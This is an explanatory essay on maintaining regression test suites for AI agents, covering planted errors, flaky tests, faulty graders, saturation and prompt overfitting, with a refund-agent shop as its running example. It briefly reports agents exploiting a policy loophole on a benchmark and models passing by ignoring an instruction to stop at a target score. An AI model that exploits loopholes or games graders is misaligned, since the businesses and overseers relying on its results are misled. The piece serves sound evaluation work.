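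In another collection, a similar classifier located 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which read everything up to that point, did slightly better on natural errors (54.5%) than on planted ones (48.1%). However, all the coding failures in this collection were planted, while most failures in agent tasks were natural. On agent tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 to 12.5 percentage points, which could be chance. An agent told to make a mistake may also write differently from one that never received a rule, so these results may not apply to deleted instructions.

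Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by starting from real ones. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 14 kinds of error that earlier researchers had identified in more than 150 real failures, planted them in successful runs, and kept the 9,533 runs that then failed. Real agents may still make these kinds of error in different proportions.

That difference may matter less for some purposes. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the cause of data errors, compares planted faults with ten real incidents. The two sets had no types of fault in common, and nearly all the real incidents involved wrong logic that produced no error message. Three models nevertheless ranked in the same order on both sets. With three models, this would happen by chance one time in six.

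### A weak suite or a harmless deletion

When a prompt mutant survives, the tests may be too weak, or the agent may not have needed the deleted text. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a model trained to use no more access than a task requires. The model completed 97.63% of runs safely, both with the full prompt and without the wording about limited access. Removing that wording lowered the untrained model's rate only slightly, from 61.65% to 60.92%. Missing this deletion on the trained model doesn't show that a suite is weak, because the model doesn't rely on the wording.

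The effect of a deletion also varies between agents. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) reports on two agents that turn questions into database queries. Removing the detailed instructions and worked examples cut one agent's prompt from 1,320 words to 530, and accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points (p = 0.08). The other agent's prompt went from 559 words to 381, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

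If the shop deletes its 30-day rule and no test fails, it should first check that the suite includes a late refund request and that the case had enough trials. If the agent still declines a refund on day 41, the model may be defaulting to 30 days because that limit is common. The shop can rule this out by changing the limit to 60 days, which the model is unlikely to default to, instead of deleting it. An agent that follows its prompt should then pay the refund on day 41, so the original test, which expects a refusal, should fail in most trials. If it doesn't, either the grader is broken or the agent is not following the prompt.

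The shop should keep the day-41 case even if the deletion is harmless today, because the next model may need to be told the rule, and the case would be the only warning that somebody had deleted it.

Developers already delete prompt lines one at a time to find out what each line does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this an ablation, which means removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else unchanged. Anthropic did it with Claude Code's prompt. Mutation testing uses the same kind of deletion to check whether the tests can detect a fault. If the pass rate falls, the team learns that the line matters and that the tests can detect its absence. If the pass rate doesn't change, the team can't tell whether the line is unnecessary or the tests fail to detect its effect.

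### Planting faults in the answers

The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing its graders separately. It can take a trace in which the agent handled a refund correctly, change the payment from $80 to $800, and check that the grader now fails it. The agent doesn't have to run again, so its randomness doesn't affect the result, and anyone can see that the altered trace is wrong.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Mubric* to improve the rubrics, or scoring guides, that a language model follows when it grades answers. They compared 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers and turned the defects they found into 201 operators, such as keeping the final answer but making one step of the reasoning invalid. For a new task, a model plants suitable defects in a good answer. If the score barely falls, another step revises the rubric and retests it on the same defects.

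On 703 tasks, the resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 57.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the best rival method. Operators drawn from real defects also worked better than ones a model invented for each task, which is some evidence that realism matters when planting faults. But 57.3% is a poor result for a grader. The shop should use ordinary code instead of rubrics wherever it can, such as to check the amount of a refund, and a few altered traces are enough to show that the check works.

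## What it costs to keep a test suite trustworthy

A team can show that a grader works today by altering a few traces. It then has to keep the grader, the expected answers and the test environment correct as the product changes, and someone has to investigate every false alarm. Researchers have measured how much effort several of these tasks take for ordinary software. For agents, most of the evidence comes from teams' accounts of their own experience.

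### Flaky tests in ordinary software

In 2016, Memon and colleagues studied a month of Google's test results, in which 115,160 test targets both passed and failed at least once. Of these, 46,694, or 41%, were flaky. That is less than 1% of the 5.56 million targets affected by changes, but real breakages were also rare, so flaky targets made up a large part of the failures developers saw. They decided against the common shortcut of rerunning whatever failed recently, because it would mostly have picked flaky tests. They also considered it impossible to eliminate all flaky tests, since a test can fail because a server is slow to respond.

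*Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration* (Leinen, Elsner and colleagues, 2024) cites higher counts from earlier studies at Microsoft and Google, which found some flakiness in 4% to 16% of tests and in 1.5% of test runs. The share of tests found to be flaky depends on how many runs are observed, because a test that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of passing 100 runs in a row.

In 2018, Mark Harman and Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook, proposed that developers assume all tests are flaky. A tester who accepts this treats each result as a sample and asks how often a test fails when nothing is wrong. Bhardwaj's three-way verdict for agents is based on much the same idea.

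Rothermel and Harrold's theory assumes determinism, but large companies have long tested software without it. Google's rate of flaky test runs, 1.5%, is close to the 2% failure rate assumed for the shop's 200 cases. An agent is still harder to deal with. At Google, a minority of tests caused the trouble, so engineers could treat those tests differently from the rest, whereas any case that runs a model may vary. A flaky software test is also often caused by a fault in the test itself, which customers never notice. If the refund agent pays a late refund in one trial out of ten, it can do the same with customers, because they use the same agent.

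### The price of a false alarm

Leinen and colleagues calculated how much time developers at one company, CQSE, spent on flaky tests, using up to five years of records from a product with about 30 developers and a million lines of code. The total was at least 2.5% of their working time: 1.1% investigating failures, 1.3% repairing tests and 0.1% building tools to track them. For a team of 30, that is three quarters of one person's job.

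Each failed run of CQSE's build and test process cost $5.67 in developers' time, while automatic reruns of failed tests cost about $3 a month. (The paper gives the cost of a single rerun as 0.02 cents in one place and 2 cents in another, and the monthly bill fits the lower figure.) CQSE therefore raised the limit from one rerun to five. It also logs every flaky failure, and each week developers review the worst tests and open tickets to repair them. Over the next five months, about one suite run in 20 contained a flaky failure that a single rerun would not have exposed.

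These costs show up in time sheets and computing bills. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), which draws on interviews with 14 practitioners, also cites industrial reports that flaky tests destroy trust in the suite as they accumulate. This loss of trust seems likely and probably matters more than 2.5% of working time, but Leinen and colleagues' model doesn't account for developers who stop believing test failures.

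Reruns are much less cost-effective for an agent. Assuming an investigation still costs $5.67, one rerun at 80 cents a trial saves money only if more than about 14% of failures are false alarms. At $5 a trial, the threshold is 88%.

### What the usual remedies hide

CQSE reports a failure only if the test also fails every rerun. Like the single retry considered for the shop's 200 cases, this hides real regressions as well as flaky failures, and five reruns hide far more of them than one:

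| How often the test fails after the change | Reported without reruns | Reported with one rerun | Reported with five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (a flaky test, nothing broken) | 2% | 0.04% | Almost never |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 26% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Leinen and colleagues defend reruns by arguing that the latest change usually didn't cause the flakiness, so developers can merge it and deal with the flaky test later. They also expect frequent testing to expose intermittent bugs eventually, because most tests run many times on nearly the same code. Neither argument helps the shop much, because a new prompt can easily raise the failure rate of the day-41 case from 10% to 50%, and CQSE's rule would still let that change through 98% of the time. The shop can still rerun a failed case, but it should do so to estimate the pass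 rate, and it should record every result so that a later pass doesn't erase the failure.

Quarantine is a blunter remedy. Developers move a known flaky test out of the suite that can block a change, or ignore its results. This stops the false alarms but also removes the protection the test provided. Leinen and colleagues point to a case study in which flaky tests were also good at revealing ordinary, repeatable faults, and to other research linking ignored flaky tests to lower product quality. For an agent, quarantine removes the cases that most need testing. The day-41 refund case would be among the first removed because it fails intermittently.

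Test selection can avoid some false alarms without permanently dropping a test. When Shi and colleagues replayed builds from 22 Java projects, the selection tools they compared missed 39 failures that a full run had produced, and all but one were flaky. The tools had skipped tests that the change couldn't affect, and those tests happened to fail in the full run. The shop doesn't get this benefit when it edits its prompt, because the edit can affect every case.

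The third remedy uses a test's past failure rate. Kondareddy and colleagues describe how Google uses this rate to search for the change that broke a test. As a simplified example, suppose 1% of changes break a certain test, a broken test always fails, and the test fails 2% of the time on good code. After one failure, there is a 34% chance that the latest change caused it. After a second failure on the same code, the chance is 96%. If the test fails 20% of the time on good code, it takes five failures in a row to be equally sure.

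This uses the evidence better than a fixed number of reruns, but the calculation assumes that a broken test always fails, so one pass clears the change completely. It also uses the old failure rate as the baseline. If the agent has been paying late refunds in 10% of trials since its launch, the model won't flag them. A team needs a limit on how often the agent may fail, as well as a comparison with its past failure rate.

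At the time of the paper, Google automatically reversed a change only if, based on these calculations, the change seemed to have broken at least ten targets. Only about a quarter of breaking changes break that many.

### Why tests fail and why developers delete them

Even a test that fails every time may be wrong. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, examined 61 open-source Java projects. They looked for a single failed build between two successful ones, reran it three times, and checked whether the developers had fixed the program or the tests. For the 935 failed builds that they could rerun, the results work out as follows:

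| Cause of the failure | Share of failed builds |
|---|---|
| Bug in the program | 64.6% |
| Wrong or outdated test | 22.6% |
| Flaky test | 12.8% |

In more than a third of the failures, then, developers went looking for a bug that wasn't there. The flaky share is probably too low, because Labuschagne and colleagues counted a failure as consistent if all three reruns passed, even though the same build had failed the first time. A test that fails in 10% of runs would pass all three reruns 73% of the time. The split between bugs and bad tests is also approximate. In 22% of the consistent failures, developers had changed both the program and the tests, and the researchers divided these by how many lines of each had changed.

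Some of the bad tests relied on unwritten assumptions. One test deleted a user by an email address in capital letters, although the database stored the address in lower case. The test passed while the project used a database that ignores case, and failed on one that doesn't.

*Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution* (Pinto, Sinha and Orso, 2012) found that developers of six Java programs deleted more failing tests (1,594) than they repaired (1,121), but few of the deletions seem to have discarded useful tests. Of the deleted tests, 93% no longer compiled, mostly because the code they called had been removed. Pinto, Sinha and Orso also read 30 of the deleted tests that compiled but failed, and all were obsolete.

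*Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications* (Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha, 2025) confirms this with better data. It covers 449,592 commits in seven projects, and the researchers checked by hand that each deleted test was really gone, because Pinto and colleagues had counted many tests as deleted that developers had only renamed or moved. Fewer than one commit in 200 deleted a test. In the six projects where the researchers could establish the reason, 91.4% of the 7,326 deleted tests had checked code that no longer existed. Another 1.6% were failing, all of them placeholders that the developers had written to fail.

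The remaining 7% still passed, and nearly all of these came from one project. So developers hardly ever delete a test just because it always passes. When they did, they were sometimes wrong to think it redundant: a fifth of these deletions reduced the share of the code that the tests covered. (All of this comes from a few well-established open-source projects. Teams under more commercial pressure may be less patient with a failing test.)

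When a developer removes a function, the tests that call it stop compiling, so the developer has to deal with them. In 62% of cases, developers deleted the obsolete test in the same commit as the code. For the rest, the median delay was one day and the longest was 31 days. The shop will not get this help, because no compiler checks a refund policy written in English. If the shop shortens its 30-day refund period, an outdated case may still pass, for example if it only checks whether the agent was polite about the 30-day rule. The shop could label each case with the policy paragraphs it depends on, so that anyone who edits a paragraph gets a list of cases to review.

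In Pinto and colleagues' data, only 10% of test repairs changed just the checks on the result. Most of the others changed how the test called the program, for example by adding a step or removing an input. This suggests that the repair work for an agent's tests will be in the equivalent part, the starting state: the test database, the simulated tools and the scripted customer. These have to be updated whenever the real ones change, even when the right answer stays the same.

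### Graders that reject good work

Agent suites contain wrong tests too, and the resulting scoring errors can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found several faults. One grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the expected numbers impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

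Anthropic made both changes before it reported the new score, so we can't tell how much of the 53-point rise was due to the graders. The distinction hardly matters to a team deciding whether to adopt a model, because a score of 42% would have led the team to turn down a model that could do nearly all of the work.

A faulty grader can also rank agents incorrectly. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had tasks that told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to beat that score. The grader therefore passed models that ignored the instruction and failed those that stopped at the stated target. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in one particular place.

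Anthropic's best-known example is less clear-cut. In a flight-booking task on a customer-service benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed it, although Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. That may be true, but the airline might disagree. If the shop's agent found a loophole that let it refund the day-41 speaker, the customer would be delighted and the grader would be right to fail it. An unexpected solution shows that the task's author missed something, and somebody who knows the business has to decide whether to correct the grader or close the loophole.

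Graders that use a language model make mistakes, and these matter most in a suite that nearly always passes. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend measuring the share of real failures that the grader catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. Suppose these are 80% and 95%. In 1,000 trials of an agent that fails 2% of the time, the grader will catch 16 of the 20 real failures and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 good results, so about three out of four alarms will be false. The same grader would be quite useful on a new agent that fails half the time, because only about 6% of its alarms would be false.

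No equivalent of Labuschagne and colleagues' table seems to exist for the regression suites of deployed agents. Anthropic's cases show that serious faults happen, including in benchmarks by experienced teams, but they are a few examples that somebody noticed, so they can't show how common such faults are. Anthropic advises distrusting a failure if somebody reading the trace can't see what the agent did wrong.

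### Suites that go out of date

A test case can be correct when it is written and become wrong later, even if nobody changes it. Anthropic mentions research agents, whose correct answers change as the websites and documents they search are updated. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale if a case expects the agent to quote a specific delivery price. Having the grader look up the current price avoids some of this, but neither the agent nor the grader will then catch a mistake in the price list.

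The shop's frozen copy of its tools and database also goes out of date. Running a few harmless requests, such as order look-ups, against both the copy and the live system would show when their replies start to differ in form. Anthropic adds that trials can interfere with one another through leftover files, stored data or a shortage of memory. If ten trials fail because one machine ran out of memory, the shop has seen one fault, but the formulas for how many trials to run will count ten independent failures.

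A suite can also become less informative as the agent improves. Anthropic calls a suite saturated when an agent passes every solvable task. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from between 30% and 40% to more than 80% in about a year. When only hard tasks are left, large improvements produce small changes in the score. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at short coding tasks and missed the gains on longer ones. Qodo then built new tests with longer tasks.

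Faulty graders are a bigger problem when an agent scores high. Suppose five of 100 tasks have graders that reject every correct answer. If the agent fails 50 tasks, those five are a tenth of the failures. If it fails only seven, those five are most of the failures, and a developer who works through the list will spend most of the time on problems the agent doesn't have.

A saturated suite can still catch regressions, but a team can't use its score to tell a good model from a better one.

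When a team repairs the suite by adding and removing cases, it also loses the ability to compare new scores with old ones. Husain and Shankar accept this and would track long-term progress through figures such as revenue or the number of active users. To decide on a single release, the shop can run the old and new agents on the current suite, or compare them only on the cases that have not changed.

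### When the team tunes the prompt to the tests

Each time a team edits the prompt in response to test results, some information about the test cases gets into the prompt. Sometimes this is obvious, as when somebody adds a line about speakers because the speaker case failed. But it also happens when nobody copies anything from a case.

Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its prompt on 50 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions are equally good and each passes any case 80% of the time, the best of the 20 will typically score about 90% by chance alone. The shop will believe it has gained ten points, but customers will see no improvement.

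The shop can catch this mistake by holding out another 50 cases and running only the winning prompt on them. The expected score is 80%, because those cases played no part in the choice. But chance typically moves the score on 50 cases by five or six points, so the shop would want more cases or several trials of each before drawing a conclusion from the gap.

For graders that use a language model, Husain and Shankar recommend setting aside 10% to 20% of the labelled examples for possible use in the grader's prompt, using 40% to 45% to compare versions of the prompt, and keeping the rest for one final check. If that check goes badly, the team needs new examples for the next attempt, because the old ones have now influenced its decisions. Following this advice matters more when a tool improves the prompt automatically, because the tool may run hundreds or thousands of evaluations and can exploit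 chance differences much faster than a person can.

Training a model on the test cases is a more severe form of the same problem. If the shop trains a model on old support conversations, it should first remove the ones its test cases came from. Otherwise the model may repeat the answer it saw, and the case will pass even if the agent can't handle a similar customer.

Once the team has tuned the agent to a case, that case can still catch a regression, but its pass rate is no longer a fair estimate of how the agent treats similar customers. When somebody has read a held-out case's traces and changed the prompt because of them, the team can therefore move the case into the everyday suite and write a new one to replace it. Programmers testing ordinary software have less of this work, because their held-out inputs are often easy to generate and rewording a comment doesn't change a refund function's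 answer on day 30.

### When to skip or retire a case

*The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a system, tested at Microsoft, that estimates the cost of running a test and the cost of skipping it, then chooses the cheaper option. Running a test costs three cents a minute in machine time, plus the risk of a false alarm, which costs $9.60 of an engineer's time to inspect. Skipping it costs nothing unless the test would have found a defect, which then spreads further, affects more engineers and becomes harder to trace.

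An unreliable test can cost more in people's time than in computing. For example, if a test takes ten minutes and raises a false alarm in 4% of its runs, each run costs 30 cents in machine time and an average of 38 cents in time spent dealing with false alarms.

Herzig and colleagues replayed more than 26 months of Windows, Office and Dynamics development, with over 37 million test runs, and found that the rule would have halved the number of runs. Labuschagne and colleagues summarise the results as 35% to 50% of tests skipped, with 0.2% to 13% of defects escaping. These defects escaped only to a later stage, because the system still ran every test on every change at least once before the change reached the main version of the product. That requirement is essential because the system estimates a test's chance of finding a defect from the test's own record. It therefore treats a test that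 has never found a defect as safe to skip, even if the test checks for something that has not gone wrong yet.

The shop can apply the same reasoning to its day-41 case. Fourteen trials at 80 cents each cost $11.20. If a change brought back the 20% failure rate, the shop would wrongly pay about ten refunds a month, or $800 if each order cost as much as the speaker. If the shop would take a month to notice, the test is worth running whenever the chance that a change brings the failure back is above about 1.5%. A long record of passes can't easily show that the chance is lower, because even at 1.5% per change, there would be an almost 50% chance that none of 50 changes brought the failure back.

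This is a reason to be careful with Husain and Shankar's advice to cut back on cases that always pass, although they make an exception for very harmful failures. Anthropic keeps passed tasks in the regression suite and adds harder ones elsewhere. This is safer, but each run costs more as the suite grows. The Java developers whom Bhatta and colleagues studied mostly deleted tests only after the feature being tested was gone, but a test that runs in milliseconds costs almost nothing to keep.

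Of these rules, only Microsoft's comes with a measurement of the regressions missed by skipping tests. Nobody has published how many regressions retired agent cases would have caught. The shop could collect this evidence by moving retired cases to an archive and running the whole archive whenever it changes models. If archived cases start to fail, the shop is retiring cases too early.

### Who looks after the suite

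Herzig and colleagues observe that some older tests in long-lived products have no owner. These tests keep running and slowing down every change, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether they still matter. At CQSE, a project group maintains the tool for tracking flaky tests, and the weekly review ensures that somebody looks at the results.

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing the work on its own evals and found it most effective for a dedicated team to own the shared infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run them. It also encourages product managers, customer-success staff and salespeople to contribute tasks, since they know what users expect and a coding agent can do the programming for them.

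Husain and Shankar are more worried about inconsistent standards. For most small and medium-sized companies, they recommend giving a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final say on what counts as a good result. If a larger company needs several reviewers, the reviewers should first label the same examples separately, then discuss their disagreements and write the outcome into the grading rules. Husain and Shankar also warn against hiring outsiders to read the traces, because the team then learns nothing from the failures. The two arrangements can work together. Anyone at the shop could propose a case, and the head of customer support could decide the right answer. All of this is advice from experience, and neither Anthropic nor Husain and Shankar give figures comparing the arrangements.

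Tests graded by a language model take the most time to maintain. Husain and Shankar expect such a grader to need weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts. A small team can probably maintain only a few of these graders, which is one more reason to check refunds with ordinary code.

An owner is most useful when a failing case is blocking a release. The developer who wants to release the change has an incentive to decide that the case is wrong. Sometimes it will be, since the tests caused about a quarter of the consistent failures in the projects Labuschagne and colleagues studied. The team therefore can't simply forbid edits to failing cases, but it can require someone other than that developer to approve them.
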